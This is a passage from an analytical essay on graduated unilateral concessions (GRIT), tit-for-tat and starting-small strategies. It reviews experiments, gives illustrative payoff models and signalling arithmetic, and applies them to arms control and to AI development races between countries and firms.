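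Competitors had little reason to reward an opponent who always held back, since such an opponent never penalized them for pushing. It is more surprising that the cooperators did not respond either. But in the last ten rounds, when every subject faced an opponent who always held back, competitors took advantage of this somewhat more often than cooperators did.

The competitors also rated people in general as more competitive and less truthful than the cooperators did. That may help explain why GRIT worked on them. A suspicious player can check an announcement against what the opponent then does, but has nothing to check when the opponent is generous without announcing it.

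Tit-for-tat probably had too little time to work. Against a subject who holds back about half the time, it also holds back about half the time, as the simulated player had already done for the previous ten rounds. Subjects could easily have missed that their opponent's moves now depended on their own.

Pilisuk (1984), in *Experimenting with the Arms Race*, got a better result for tit-for-tat. He returned to the simulated arms race and had some subjects play an opponent programmed either to match their moves or to be conciliatory. Both strategies were "markedly effective" in moving subjects towards disarmament. Both laboratories found that a conciliatory strategy works, but their results differ on whether simple matching does. The games differed, and a player who can disarm by degrees may find it easier to notice and respond to matching.

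Pairs of real players in Pilisuk's experiments behaved much worse than his scripted players. In some versions of the game, a player could ask to inspect the other's weapons before the decisive move, or launch a surprise attack. Players used the inspections to deceive each other. Some attacked first out of fear, even when an attack had almost no chance of success.

It is hard to tell which part of GRIT accounts for its effect. Lindskold's GRIT player made announcements, kept its word and sometimes retaliated, while the control player did none of this on purpose. In another experiment, subjects first penalised an opponent, who retaliated to varying degrees and then made a series of honest promises to cooperate. Subjects who had met retaliation equal to their own penalties were more cooperative at first than those who had met retaliation of 5 or 20 points, but the advantage faded, probably because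 the opponent did nothing when subjects exploited its promises. Promises from an opponent who had never retaliated were not significantly less effective than promises from one who had retaliated equally. This gives only weak support to the idea that a show of strength makes later concessions more persuasive. Being able to respond to exploitation after a promise may matter more, but the experiment did not test this.

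Adding tit-for-tat to GRIT also brought no advantage over GRIT alone in an experiment with 120 subjects and six levels of cooperation to choose from. *Response of Cooperators and Competitors in a Simulated Arms-Race* (Stone, 1996) also used a six-choice game, with 40 subjects. Cooperators and competitors both responded cooperatively to GRIT and did not differ from each other, in line with the main 1983 result. But all 40 subjects faced the same strategy, so the study does not show how GRIT compares with other strategies, and with so few subjects it could have missed a moderate difference between cooperators and competitors.

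### Cheap first steps and costly ones

Yoder and Haynes (2020), in *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma*, asked how much a first concession reassures the other side when nobody can make announcements. They recruited 321 people, almost all undergraduates, for sessions at Purdue University, and paid them according to their results. Each game paired two real players at random and gave each a "benign" or a "hostile" set of payoffs:

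| | Other holds back | Other pushes |
|---|---|---|
| **Benign player holds back** | $1.00 | $0 |
| **Benign player pushes** | $0.67 | $0.33 |
| **Hostile player holds back** | $0.67 | $0 |
| **Hostile player pushes** | $1.00 | $0.33 |

Hostile players had the payoffs of a Prisoner's Dilemma, and benign players had those of an assurance game. With these payoffs, a benign player should hold back only if its partner is more than 50% likely to do the same. Players knew their own type and the chance that their partner was benign, which was one in three, one in two or two in three. When that chance is one in three, a benign player should push unless something makes it think its partner is more likely to be benign.

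Players could do that in a first round, where the payoffs were those in the table multiplied by a factor between 0.2 and 2. A player who held back while their partner pushed therefore earned less than if they had pushed too, by about 7 cents at the lowest stakes and about 66 cents at the highest. Each player then guessed the other's type, and they played a second round at the payoffs in the table.

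When the first-round stakes were low, hostile players often held back, hoping to fool a benign partner into holding back later. Benign players made fewer than 60% of the concessions at the lowest stakes. If the three levels of trust came up about equally often, around half of all players were benign, so conceding at those stakes was weak evidence of good intentions. At the highest stakes, benign players made nearly 85% of the concessions, but few of them were willing to take the risk. Pairs of benign players reached mutual restraint in the second round most often when the first-round stakes were intermediate.

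Yoder and Haynes found that benign pairs cooperated much less often than theory predicted. They were testing a model by the political scientist Andrew Kydd, in which benign players can always find a first step that reassures each other, however little trust they start with. They chose 18 combinations of stakes and trust to favour the model. By their calculation, benign pairs should always cooperate in the second round under 14 of them. But when the chance of a benign partner was one in three, benign pairs ended up in conflict 60% to 80% of the time, even at intermediate stakes. Low trust also made benign players less willing to make the first concession.

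This is bad news for a method meant for rivals who distrust each other, and it matches Bidgood and Revill's conclusion from the Cold War record that a first step needs some trust already in place. It is also a problem for Osgood's preference for small opening steps, since the smallest ones persuaded people least. But GRIT involves a series of small, announced steps, while Yoder and Haynes's players had a single chance to reassure a partner they had only just met, with no way to explain themselves. A series might be more convincing, but their design could not test that.

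### How far the results carry

The stakes were tiny. In the 1965 game, a unit was worth a fifth of a cent, so two players who cooperated perfectly for all 55 rounds would have earned $2.20 each. It isn't obvious which way this biases the results, because small stakes make both generosity and betrayal easier. The disarmament campaigner would presumably have treated real missiles differently.

Lindskold's subjects also did not begin in a feud. Their opponent had cooperated in half of the first ten rounds, so it was more erratic than hostile. An American official judging Gorbachev's 1985 halt to nuclear testing would have interpreted it in light of decades of hostility, including the moratorium broken in 1961. The subjects were also individual students, who had no generals to persuade or allies to reassure.

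The groups were also small. The 1983 experiment split 87 people across three strategies and two personality types, or fewer than 15 to a group on average, which is weak evidence for ranking GRIT above tit-for-tat. Two more recent studies address related questions, but neither replicates the comparison between GRIT and tit-for-tat. *Trust, Conflict, and Cooperation* (Balliet and Van Lange, 2012) is a meta-analysis, a statistical pooling of earlier studies, of how trust relates to cooperation when interests conflict. *Reaching for ripeness* (Barkat, 2018) examines whether unilateral conciliatory acts make people more willing to negotiate.

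The use of scripted opponents may bias the results in GRIT's favor more than any other feature of these experiments. A scripted opponent makes every promised concession on time, even when the subject exploits it. Osgood asked leaders to do the same despite the temptation to stop, with their countries' security at stake. The students in the 1965 game were risking only a few cents a round, yet the Hawks among them who tried a concession and got nothing back had mostly stopped trying by round ten.

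## How large can a concession be and still be safe?

A small concession limits what its maker can lose, but that does not make it worth offering. A simple model shows why, and how a series of small steps can be worth starting when a single step is not. The model uses made-up numbers for illustration, and its arithmetic does not come from a published source.

### A single step

Suppose that a side loses c·x by making a concession of size x and gains b·x from its rival's restraint if the rival matches the concession, where b is greater than c. A matched concession then gives that side a net gain of (b − c)·x. If the rival doesn't match it, the side loses c·x, and this possible loss is its exposure.

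Let p be the chance of a match. On average the maker gains p·b·x and loses c·x, so it breaks even when p equals c/b, regardless of the step's size. With b = 3 and c = 1, the maker needs at least a one-in-three chance of a match. With b = 1.5 and c = 1, it needs two in three. In the arms-race game that Pilisuk and colleagues ran in 1965, each token took one unit from a player and gave his partner two, so he needed an even chance.

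Making a concession smaller reduces the possible gain and loss in proportion, but doesn't change the odds that the rival responds. If b = 3 and the rival has only a one-in-five chance of responding, a lone concession loses more than it gains on average, whatever its size.

### Letting each match pay for the next step

The odds change if each step follows only when the rival has matched the one before. The maker can then risk no more on a new step than earlier matches have brought in. If x_k is the size of step number k, the rule for every step after the first is

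c·x_k ≤ (b − c)·(x_1 + x_2 + … + x_(k−1)).

A maker that follows this rule can lose c·x_1 if no one matches its first step. After one match, it can never end up worse off than it began. The table gives the largest steps the rule allows when the first step is 1 and c = 1.

| Step | Size, b = 3 | Total gain if matched | Size, b = 1.5 | Total gain if matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0.5 |
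| 2 | 2 | 6 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 6 | 18 | 0.75 | 1.125 |
| 4 | 18 | 54 | 1.125 | 1.69 |

The second step is (b − c)/c times the size of the first, so it is larger only if b is more than twice c. Each later step is b/c times the one before. With c = 1, these later steps triple when b = 3 and grow by half when b = 1.5. But when b = 1.5, the first match yields a net gain of only 0.5, which covers a second step half the size of the first. The rival would match a concession and then see a smaller one, which is a poor way to encourage it.

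A maker that can bear a loss of c·x_1 at any stage can avoid this by adding that amount to its winnings when it works out each new step. The steps are then 1, 3, 9 and 27 with b = 3, and 1, 1.5, 2.25 and 3.375 with b = 1.5. Exposure still never exceeds c·x_1, but a late betrayal now leaves the maker as far behind as one at the start.

Computer scientists who study poker use a similar principle. A player who sticks to a sound strategy can count on a certain average result, known as the value of the game. Departing from that strategy may win more from a weak opponent, but it also exposes the player to losses. *Safe Opponent Exploitation For Epsilon Equilibrium Strategies* (Jeary and Turrini, 2023) describes methods that try to profit from an opponent's mistakes while guaranteeing at least the value of the game. Earlier work by Sam Ganzfried and Tuomas Sandholm showed that a player can do this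 by risking only what the opponent's mistakes have already given away. Lucky winnings don't count, and the same should hold for concessions. A side that pulled ahead because its rival's factory burned down would have had that gain anyway, so giving it up in concessions is a real loss.

In poker, one player's gain is the other's loss, but matched concessions benefit both sides. Damer and Gini's *Safely Using Predictions in General-Sum Normal Form Games* covers general-sum games, which include both kinds. In their method, a player weighs its confidence in its prediction of the opponent against a safety margin, the risk it will tolerate. Choosing between the two ladders above means choosing a safety margin.

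### A cheap test of the rival

Linking the steps also makes the first one worth taking when the rival is less likely to match. Suppose the rival will match either every step or none. With b = 3, a maker that plans the four steps in the table gains 54 if the rival matches and loses 1 if it doesn't, so it breaks even at a 1-in-55 chance of matching, compared with 1 in 3 for a single step. With b = 1.5, the required chance falls from 67% for a single step to 37% for all four.

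Economists have studied this under the name "starting small". Watson's *Starting Small and Commitment* (2002) models two partners who are unsure whether they can trust each other. They jointly set the stakes over time, and each can cooperate or betray. In the best equilibria, the stakes generally start low and rise, and trustworthy and untrustworthy partners soon reveal which they are. Trustworthy partners can cooperate no matter how pessimistic they are about each other at first. Partners reveal their types more slowly in his earlier paper, *Starting Small and Renegotiation* (1999), which applies a strong test of whether they would want to renegotiate their plan.

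According to a summary of a research grant on the same idea, listed in the grants database Grantome, low early stakes can lead a partner with no interest in long-term cooperation to cheat while the other side has little to lose. It gives the example of arms reductions, where countries rarely make a huge agreement quickly because cheating by one would be disastrous for the other.

However, if the next step is much larger than this one, a rival that intends to cheat does better by matching now and cheating later. The rule limits the damage, since the side making the concession ends up no worse off than when it started, but steps that grow quickly are a weaker test of the rival's intentions.

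### Why the rival would match

The rival already has the benefit of a concession when it decides whether to match it. With b = 3 and the steps in the table, the step of 6 gives the rival 18 whatever it does next, and the rival gives up 6 if it matches. Its reason to match is the next step, of 18, which is worth 54 to the rival and comes only if it matches.

If d is the chance that the next step will follow, the prospect of that step alone makes matching worthwhile when d·b·x_(k+1) is greater than c·x_k. Rising steps therefore make up for a good deal of distrust. With b = 3, the rival needs to see more than a one-in-six chance of the second step and more than a one-in-nine chance of later ones, compared with one in three if all the steps were the same size.

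The safe sequence works less well when b = 1.5. The rival loses 1 by matching the first step and gains only 0.75 from the second, so a rival that looks one step ahead will refuse. Matching benefits it only if it also expects the third step, and even then its net gain is only 0.375. With the bolder sequence of 1, 1.5, 2.25 and 3.375, the second step is worth 2.25 to the rival, so it has a strong reason to match the first. When the shared benefit is small, the maker can't both protect itself fully after the first match and give the rival a strong reason to respond.

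Evolutionary biologists proposed a similar pattern in 1998 to explain how unrelated animals come to help each other. In their "raise-the-stakes" strategy, an individual offers a little help at a first meeting and more once its partner has matched it. In their simulations, the strategy spread through a population that gave no help, and others could not exploit it effectively. Critics replied in 1999 that raise-the-stakes would evolve into a strategy that defects, so its stability is in dispute.

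People do seem to behave this way. *The development of cooperative relationships* tested the strategy in an experiment where subjects chose how much money to give a partner and the experimenters doubled every gift (b = 2, c = 1). Donations rose over successive rounds, both with a confederate who returned the same amount and with a partner who was free to choose. Subjects also tended to raise or lower their gifts as their partner did. But the subjects were strangers who were not in a feud, so the result doesn't show how cooperation replaces hostility.

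The biologists were particularly worried about a subtler form of cheating, in which a partner gives back slightly less than it receives. The ladder still works if the maker counts only what it receives. Suppose b = 3 and the rival returns 80% of each step. Each unit conceded then brings the maker 2.4, a net gain of 1.4, and the largest safe steps are 1, 1.4 and 3.36. If the rival returns less than a third, the maker loses on every exchange and has no gains to risk on another step.

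### The trouble with a known last step

If both sides know that the step of 18 will be the last, the rival has no reason to match it, because no further steps will follow. The side making the concession can foresee this, so it won't take that step. That makes the step of 6 the last one, and the same reasoning rules it out, then the step of 2, and finally the first. If both sides reason this way and each knows that the other does, the exchange never begins.

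Experiments suggest that real people still cooperate to some extent, but less at the end. *One Step at a Time* (2020), a study of whether gradual increases help groups coordinate, describes an experiment in which Andreoni and Samuelson had subjects play a Prisoner's Dilemma exactly twice and varied how a fixed total stake was divided between the two rounds. Both their theory and their experiment favoured a small first round and a larger second one, but cooperation was still low in the high-stakes round.

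One repair is to avoid fixing a last step in advance. If each side thinks another step is likely enough, it still has a reason to match the current one. A second is to let the ladder lead to a plateau, where both sides keep up their restraint round after round and either can withdraw it. As in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, a side that cheats gains once but loses the benefit of the other's restraint in later rounds. Keeping up restraint is therefore better if the chance of another round is at least c/b, the same threshold as for a single step. With b = 3 that is one in three, and with b = 1.5 it is two in three.

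Rewards for restraint also have to remain worth giving. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022), a preliminary paper, models two states racing towards a decisive breakthrough in AI. The leader can pay the laggard not to compete, but every month of restraint widens the gap. Eventually the laggard is too far behind to be a threat, and the leader has no reason to keep paying. Expecting this, the laggard would resume research just before the payments ended. The leader, expecting that, would stop paying earlier still. The same reasoning applies at every earlier step, so the arrangement never starts. A lump sum fails too, because the laggard can take the money and keep racing.

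In their alternative, the leader shares one older discovery each time it makes a new one, and the laggard does no research. The gap stays constant, so the laggard could always re-enter the race, and that threat deters the leader from breaking the deal. If either side does break it, they race permanently. For some parameter values, the arrangement holds even if the leader can't see whether the laggard is secretly doing research. For others, it holds only if the leader can see this.

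The gap between the leader and the laggard has to be the right size. In one of the paper's worked cases, both sides keep the bargain when the leader is two discoveries ahead. If it is one ahead, the laggard prefers to race, and if it is three or more ahead, the leader prefers to stop sharing. Raising the stakes of the breakthrough can help, because a leader with more to lose will accept a deal at a wider gap. The paper cites the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty as a real bargain of this type, in which states gave up the pursuit of nuclear weapons in exchange for access to civilian nuclear technology, but acknowledges that one historian rejects that reading.

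### Contests that break the ladder

The rule protects the maker from ending up worse off than it began, but not from ending up behind its rival. With b = 3, a rival that matches the first three steps but not the fourth, of size 18, finishes 72 better off than it started, while the maker finishes at zero. If whoever is ahead takes everything, the maker has lost. Matched steps give no protection in such a contest, because they move both sides equally and leave the gap unchanged. An unmatched step of size x shifts the gap by (b + c)·x in the rival's favor, which is 4 for the first step and 72 for the fourth. Only a side with a large enough lead can safely go first, and the size of the step it can safely take depends on that lead rather than on past matches.

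The model also includes only a one-time loss from an unanswered step, but some lost ground can't be regained. Suppose an unanswered step leaves its maker at a disadvantage, so that it loses 1 in each of the next ten rounds instead of 1 in total, while a matched step still brings a net gain of 2. The exposure is then 10, and the break-even chance of a match for a single step rises from 33% to 83%.

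Gains may also be hard to keep. The rule uses gains from earlier matches to cover the possible loss on the next step, which works only if the rival cannot take those gains back. When the Soviet Union resumed nuclear testing in 1961, the future benefit of its earlier restraint disappeared immediately. If only half of the maker's net gains would survive a breakdown, the largest steps the rule allows with b = 3 fall from 1, 2, 6 and 18 to 1, 1, 2 and 4. If none would survive, every step is as exposed as the first. Some gains last, such as money saved or warheads the rival has already destroyed.

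When more than two players compete, one hold-out can remove the benefit for everyone. Suppose a concession is worthwhile only if every rival matches it, and each rival decides independently. With b = 3, a single rival needs to be 33% likely to match, but two rivals must each be 58% likely and four must each be 76% likely. Withdrawing the concession also punishes the rivals that matched it. Many formal models avoid this problem by including only two players. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), which argues that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence, models the race as a single decision by two players and leaves more players and sequential moves to future work.

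Restraint is possible even among many rivals if the last one still racing would want to stop. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models firms whose progress raises the risk of a disaster that would end all their profits. Each firm can stop once, permanently. If every firm can see immediately when another stops, none continues past the point at which the last firm still racing would want to stop, because each knows that the others will see it stop and follow. The same reasoning extends to more than two firms.

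This reassuring result fails when firms are slow to learn that a rival has stopped, or have little trust that the rival is rational. With a delay, each firm would like to stop second, and if the delay is long enough, there is an equilibrium in which nobody ever stops and disaster is certain. With low trust, every equilibrium ends in disaster. At middling levels of trust, faster detection can also do harm, because a firm then loses little by waiting for the other to stop. Stopping in this model is all or nothing and permanent, so a firm cannot use a small concession to learn about its rival.

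### Exposure measured in time

In other recent models of AI races, competitors can change speed and respond to each other, so partial restraint is possible. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that choose how fast to advance while safety knowledge advances at a fixed, slower rate. Disaster becomes possible whenever the leading firm gets ahead of safety knowledge. "Pacing" means advancing no faster than safety knowledge does.

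At low risk, racing is more profitable than mutual pacing, and no threat can make restraint last. At intermediate risk, each firm will pace if it expects the other to pace and race if it expects the other to race. In one such case, a leader slows down until its rival draws level, then resumes racing. If the rival races throughout, the leader earns 0.3396 per unit of its initial profit, compared with 0.3448 if it had raced from the start. Slowing down alone therefore lowers the leader's value by about 1.5%. This loss is small, but the leader still won't slow down if it is sure that the rival will race. If the rival responds by pacing, the slowdown leads to lasting safety for both.

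When risk is high, a leader gains by slowing down briefly even if its rival never does, because the period of safety is worth more than the lost lead. In the simple model, c is then below zero, so the first step is worth taking even if it goes unmatched.

In the middle range, both firms can keep to the pace as long as each would race for good after seeing the other break away. But a firm that can advance in secret before its new model becomes public keeps the lead it built up in the meantime. Pacing therefore holds only if the delay before the model becomes public is below some limit, which is longer when the danger is greater. With the figures from the paper's example and a constant disaster rate whenever the frontier is ahead of safety, raising that rate from 0.6 to 0.9 makes the longest tolerable delay about seven times as long.

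In a race, the risk a side takes by making a concession depends partly on how long it needs to notice and respond to a rival's advance. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) treats a leading country that has paused as safe if it can detect its rival's advance and resume work before the rival catches up.

The rival's catch-up time can be longer than the leader's head start suggests. A follower advances through its own research and by copying the leader. When the leader stops, there is less and less to copy as the gap closes, so the follower slows down. If copying closes a share δ of the gap each month, and u is the ratio of progress from copying to progress from own research at the moment of the pause, then the follower catches up in

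ln(1 + u) / δ months,

provided that its own research runs at a steady speed. A follower that is six months behind and gets 80% of its progress from copying takes about 12 months to catch a leader that stands still. Gan's full model, in which research speeds up over time, also gives 12 months. A lone pause of more than a year would therefore let the follower overtake, and a shorter one still uses up some of the time that the leader would have to respond to later surprises. The inputs come largely from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan presents them as illustrative.

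The margin shrinks even when both countries pause. They keep adding computing power, which doubles every six months in Gan's scenario, so a follower that secretly restarts later catches up faster. It would need 12 months if it restarted at the start of the pause, 8.6 months after a year and 5.7 months after two years. A leader that took ten months to discover the cheating would still be ahead if it began at the start of the pause, but would have lost its lead if it began a year later.

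Gan then asks when both countries would accept a pause with costly monitoring. In the example, mutual restraint is worth 2.5 to each country, an undetected breakout 3.2 and an open race 1.0. A country caught in time gets only the race payoff of 1.0, so a 32% chance of timely detection is enough to make cheating unattractive. As catch-up times shorten, monitoring has to become more intensive, and its cost eventually exceeds what the countries gain from the pause. The agreement lasts until month 18.9. Halving the cost of monitoring extends it to month 31.8, and doubling the cost prevents an agreement. If both countries also commit to the same safety research, which makes mutual restraint more valuable, the agreement lasts until month 25.5.

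A threat strong enough to deter cheating can still leave a country badly exposed. At the 32% detection rate, a rival that cheats anyway succeeds 68% of the time. The margins are also thinner when the rivals are nearly equal. A follower six months behind but with the same research capacity as the leader catches up in 4.4 months, and at the baseline cost of monitoring no agreement is possible. These dates depend heavily on payoffs that Gan chose for illustration, and they assume that a temporary lead is decisive. In his model, a follower that overtook a paused leader would still reach the final milestone second, so a country that cares only about reaching that milestone first would have less to fear.

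### A stopping rule

The side making concessions can decide in advance when to stop. Before the first step, it sets a budget E, the most it is prepared to lose over the whole exchange. It then keeps a running balance of its gains from the rival's responses minus its losses from its own steps, counting only gains that the rival can't take back. The loss from the next step may not exceed E plus the balance, and the concessions end when that sum reaches zero.

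With b = 3, c = 1 and a budget of 3, the maker can offer a step of 1 three times without a response. If the rival responds to the third, the maker's balance goes from −2 to 0, and the next step can cost up to 3. If the rival does not, the maker has lost 3 and stops. If each offer has an independent one-in-five chance of a response, the chance of at least one response in three offers is 49%. The budget limits how long the maker follows Osgood's advice to persist without a response, a limit his ten rules left out.

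Each step also needs a deadline for the rival's response. The maker of a moratorium gives up something every month, so extending one that has drawn no response is a new concession. Gorbachev's extensions of his nuclear test halt between 1985 and 1987 were concessions in this sense, even if he gave up little by making them. In a technological race, the deadline has to leave the maker enough time to restart before the rival catches up, and the maker needs to recalculate it as computing power grows. The maker should announce this deadline but not a final date for the exchange, since that would create a known last step.

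The maker also has to be willing to follow the rule. In a version of Gan's model that uses the scenario's danger estimates, an open race carries an 80% chance of catastrophe. At first, the leader would rather stay paused than resume racing against a rival that cheats, so its threat to restart deters nobody. The threat becomes credible only after about six months of safety research have made a race less deadly. A concession that its maker would never withdraw is unconditional, even if it was announced as conditional, and the maker should count the full loss against the budget from the start.

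## What does a small concession prove, and what happens if it is misread?

A stopping rule limits what a side can lose by going first, but a rival that means to cheat can easily match a small concession, wait for a bigger one and then take advantage of it. If trustworthy and untrustworthy rivals would both match, a match is poor evidence of which kind the first side faces.

Offensive realists, a school of international relations scholars, turn this into a general case against reassurance. They argue that states can almost never be sure of each other's intentions and must plan for the worst. Yoder and Haynes describe the realists' argument as a "Goldilocks problem". If being exploited would do serious harm, even a peaceful state won't risk a concession, but if it wouldn't, an aggressive state will make the concession too, to hide its aims until a better moment.

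### The gap between too cheap and too costly

Kydd (2000), in *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation*, argues that reassurance can work if trustworthy states will run greater risks for mutual cooperation than untrustworthy ones. In his model, both types lose equally when a rival exploits their restraint, but only the untrustworthy type also gives up a gain from exploiting the rival. Some steps should therefore be worth taking only for a trustworthy state.

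Yoder and Haynes's two-round game shows where those steps lie. A benign player earns $1 from mutual restraint and 67 cents from exploiting its partner, and a hostile player earns the reverse. If both players push, each earns 33 cents, and a player who holds back alone earns nothing. Let the first-round stakes be s times the second-round stakes, and let t be the probability each player assigns to the other being benign, which Kydd calls trust.

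A hostile player that holds back in the first round gives up 33s cents, whatever the other player does. In return, it may fool a benign partner into holding back in the second round, which is worth an extra 67 cents and happens with probability t. Faking restraint is therefore profitable unless s is greater than 2t.

A benign player that holds back in the first round gains 33s cents if its partner is benign and loses 33s cents if its partner is hostile. Two benign players who recognise each other this way each earn another 67 cents in the second round. If t is below one half, holding back is worthwhile when s is less than 2t/(1 − 2t).

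When t is one in three, the limits are 0.67 and 2. Benign players will take any first step between those limits, and hostile players won't. When t is one in ten, the limits are 0.2 and 0.25, and at one in a hundred they are 0.02 and 0.0204. So a convincing step exists at any level of trust, as Kydd claimed, but the range nearly disappears as trust falls. Two rivals who are each almost certain the other is hostile would have to set the stakes to within about 2%, and no government can measure stakes that finely.

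The smallest concession that can distinguish a sincere party from a faker grows with trust, because a faker has more to gain when it is more likely to be believed. Concessions therefore have to get larger as trust grows to keep distinguishing the two. This is a reason to increase them in steps, separate from the aim of limiting losses.

### How far belief should move

A concession should reassure a rival only to the extent that trustworthy sides make it more often than untrustworthy ones. In Yoder and Haynes's experiment, the share of concessions made by benign players rose from under 60% at the lowest stakes to nearly 85% at the highest. If half the players were benign, a benign player was at most one and a half times as likely as a hostile one to make a concession at the lowest stakes, and nearly six times as likely at the highest.

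A rival updates its belief by converting the probability to odds and multiplying by the likelihood ratio. If it puts the chance of good faith at 20%, its odds are 1 to 4. A concession that gives up little, with a ratio of 1.5, raises them to 1.5 to 4, or about 27%.

| Belief in the other's good faith | After a cheap step | After a costly step |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 14% | 39% |
| 20% | 27% | 59% |
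| 33% | 43% | 74% |

A benign player holds back only if it is more than 50% confident that it can trust its rival. If it starts at 20%, one concession that requires a large sacrifice is enough to make it hold back, but one that requires little sacrifice is not.

People don't all learn equally well from a concession. Even where a benign player did best by holding back in the first round, Yoder and Haynes's subjects pushed 43.4% of the time. When their partners made a concession, these pushers' trust rose by 19 percentage points on average, compared with 25 for benign players who had held back. The pushers then guessed their partner's type correctly 65% of the time, compared with 79% for those who had held back.

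*Roundtable XI-4* (Jervis, Stein and colleagues, 2019) discusses *Trusting Enemies*, a book by the political scientist Nicholas Wheeler. In the roundtable, Janice Gross Stein recalls that once leaders have classed another state as an enemy, they tend to explain away its peaceful signals. Wheeler adds that a signal is only as costly as its receiver thinks it is. The Soviet Union may have given something up when it halted nuclear tests in 1985, but officials in Washington who believed it had just finished testing thought it had given up nothing.

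Stein's example of a signal that did get through is a large one, President Sadat of Egypt's visit to Israel in 1977. Most senior Israeli leaders read his intentions correctly. Two years of hard bargaining followed, which she thinks would have been inconceivable without the shock of the visit. The agreement they reached has lasted even though Sadat and the Israeli prime minister, Menachem Begin, disliked each other intensely. This counts against relying on small steps alone, at least where the two sides' hostile views of each other are as settled as they were between Egypt and Israel.

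### Does good behaviour on small matters carry over?

Bidgood cites a related objection from Wheeler, that nothing in GRIT ensures a rival that has matched small steps will be trustworthy on larger ones, where the "temptation to behave opportunistically increases". In the payoffs above, matching a step at a fifth of the full stakes costs a hostile player about 7 cents. Matching therefore shows only that the player will give up that much, while the prize for cheating at full stakes is 67 cents.

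Small matched concessions can add up as evidence that a rival is trustworthy, but only if at least some untrustworthy rivals would have given in to the temptation to cheat along the way. If each match multiplies the odds of trustworthiness by 1.5, four in a row raise a 20% belief to 56%, about as far as one major concession would. This calculation assumes that every match is a fresh test. A rival that plans to match all the small steps and then break the large one will pass the fourth test as surely as the first, so if every untrustworthy rival is this patient, the later matches add no evidence.

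The design of the exchange affects how many hostile states would cooperate. *Trust, cooperation, and the tradeoffs of reciprocity* (2024) models a state that is unsure of another's intentions and must choose how strictly to return what it receives. Strict reciprocity gives hostile states a strong reason to cooperate, so cooperation is weaker evidence of good intentions. A looser policy makes cooperation more convincing but gets less of it from hostile states in the meantime. The article illustrates the choice with British policy before the First World War.

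Osgood's method, GRIT, exposes the maker of a concession to more risk than the stricter general method does. Under the stricter method, the maker offers a larger step only after a match, so even a cheat has a reason to match. GRIT invites an answer without making the next step depend on it, so a match is better evidence of goodwill. If the contest will continue indefinitely and each side can watch the other, it is enough that a cheat keeps matching out of self-interest. The maker needs proof of goodwill only if the stakes are about to jump or monitoring is about to stop.

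A stronger reply to Wheeler is that some concessions can hurt a cheat more than an honest side. Yoder and Haynes list such steps from earlier research, including passing up an easy chance to expand and spending on weapons that are mainly useful for defence. A state that only wants security gives up much less by taking these steps than an aggressive state does. Osgood's proposal to turn the American early-warning system into a two-way mechanism would work the same way, since it would hurt only a country that meant to strike first.

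Steps that are hard to reverse also hurt a cheat more, because it plans to take advantage later and a destroyed weapon leaves it less to do that with. A cheat that wants only one thing, such as a lead in missiles, can easily give ground on everything else, so steps in several fields help because they are more likely to affect what it wants.

### Fearful rivals and greedy ones

Robert Jervis's 1976 book *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* describes the main danger of misjudging a rival, which is choosing a response that makes it push harder. Some rivals push because they are afraid, and others because they want what the other side has. A threat makes a frightened rival push harder, while a concession calms it. A threat restrains a rival that seeks gain, but a concession leads it to expect that more pressure will bring more. People who favour reassurance usually cite the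 outbreak of war in 1914, and people who favour firmness cite the concessions to Hitler in the 1930s.

In Kydd's model, enough confidence in the other player's restraint stops a benign player from pushing but makes pushing more attractive to a hostile one. Two frightened rivals pushing against each other look just like two greedy ones from outside.

In the simple model of a concession, the maker gives up c and gains b if the rival matches it. Suppose that an unmatched concession also encourages a greedy rival to push harder, so that the maker loses a further e. The maker then breaks even when the chance of a match is (c + e)/(b + e). With b = 3 and c = 1, the required chance is one in three if e = 0, one in two if e = 1, and two in three if e = 3.

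A rival's failure to match a small concession doesn't show whether it is greedy or frightened. A greedy rival may match the concession to disguise its aims, and a frightened one may be too suspicious to match it. How the rival uses the concession is better evidence. If it takes advantage of what the other side gave up, greed is the likelier explanation, and if it carries on as before, fear or indifference is.

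### How one mistake becomes a feud

Rivals can fall out by accident even when both mean well. In 1999 the United States bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing three people and injuring 20. It said it had meant to hit a Serbian government building but had used an outdated map. *Don't Look Back in Anger* (Herrera and Kydd, 2023) classes this as an implementation error, in which a state does something other than what it intended. In a divergent perception, a state does what it intended but the other side sees something else.

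Tit-for-tat handles both badly. Below, B pushes by mistake in round 2. The lower half shows a variant called contrite tit-for-tat.

| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Tit-for-tat: A** | holds back | holds back | pushes | holds back | pushes |
| **Tit-for-tat: B** | holds back | pushes (mistake) | holds back | pushes | holds back |
| **Contrite: A** | holds back | holds back | pushes | holds back | holds back |
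| **Contrite: B** | holds back | pushes (mistake) | holds back | holds back | holds back |

After one mistake, the two tit-for-tat players take turns pushing until another mistake happens. If the player whose turn it is to hold back pushes instead, both push until the next mistake. If mistakes are equally likely in either direction, each of the four possible outcomes occurs a quarter of the time in the long run. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the players average 2.25 a round, compared with 3 under steady restraint. The average is the same whether mistakes are common or very rare, because rare mistakes also take longer to repair. Molander (1985), in *The Optimal Level of Generosity in a Selfish, Uncertain Environment*, showed that tit-for-tat's performance deteriorates drastically at arbitrarily low levels of error.

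Rivals who exchange concessions usually take turns, which makes a mistake more damaging than if they moved at the same time. If each side copies the other's last move, one mistaken escalation draws another in reply, and so on, with no round of restraint in between. Zagorsky, Reiter and colleagues (2013), in *Forgiver triumphs in alternating Prisoner's Dilemma*, studied this turn-taking game with errors and found that forgiveness helps keep cooperation stable.

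Tit-for-tat owes much of its reputation to computer tournaments that the political scientist Robert Axelrod ran around 1980, in which programs played the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma without such errors. Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*, recovered the 63 original entries and reran the second tournament 25,000 times. Tit-for-tat won 63% of the runs, and an entry by Otto Borufsen won 31%. Borufsen's entry plays much like tit-for-tat but has extra rules for escaping mutual pushing and alternating reprisals. Knight and colleagues conclude that the original field especially favoured tit-for-tat, and that several lesser-known entries do well when errors occur.

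### How much to forgive

Generous tit-for-tat always returns restraint but lets some pushes go unanswered. If it forgives too many, the other side can push without consequence, so there is a maximum safe rate of forgiveness, g.

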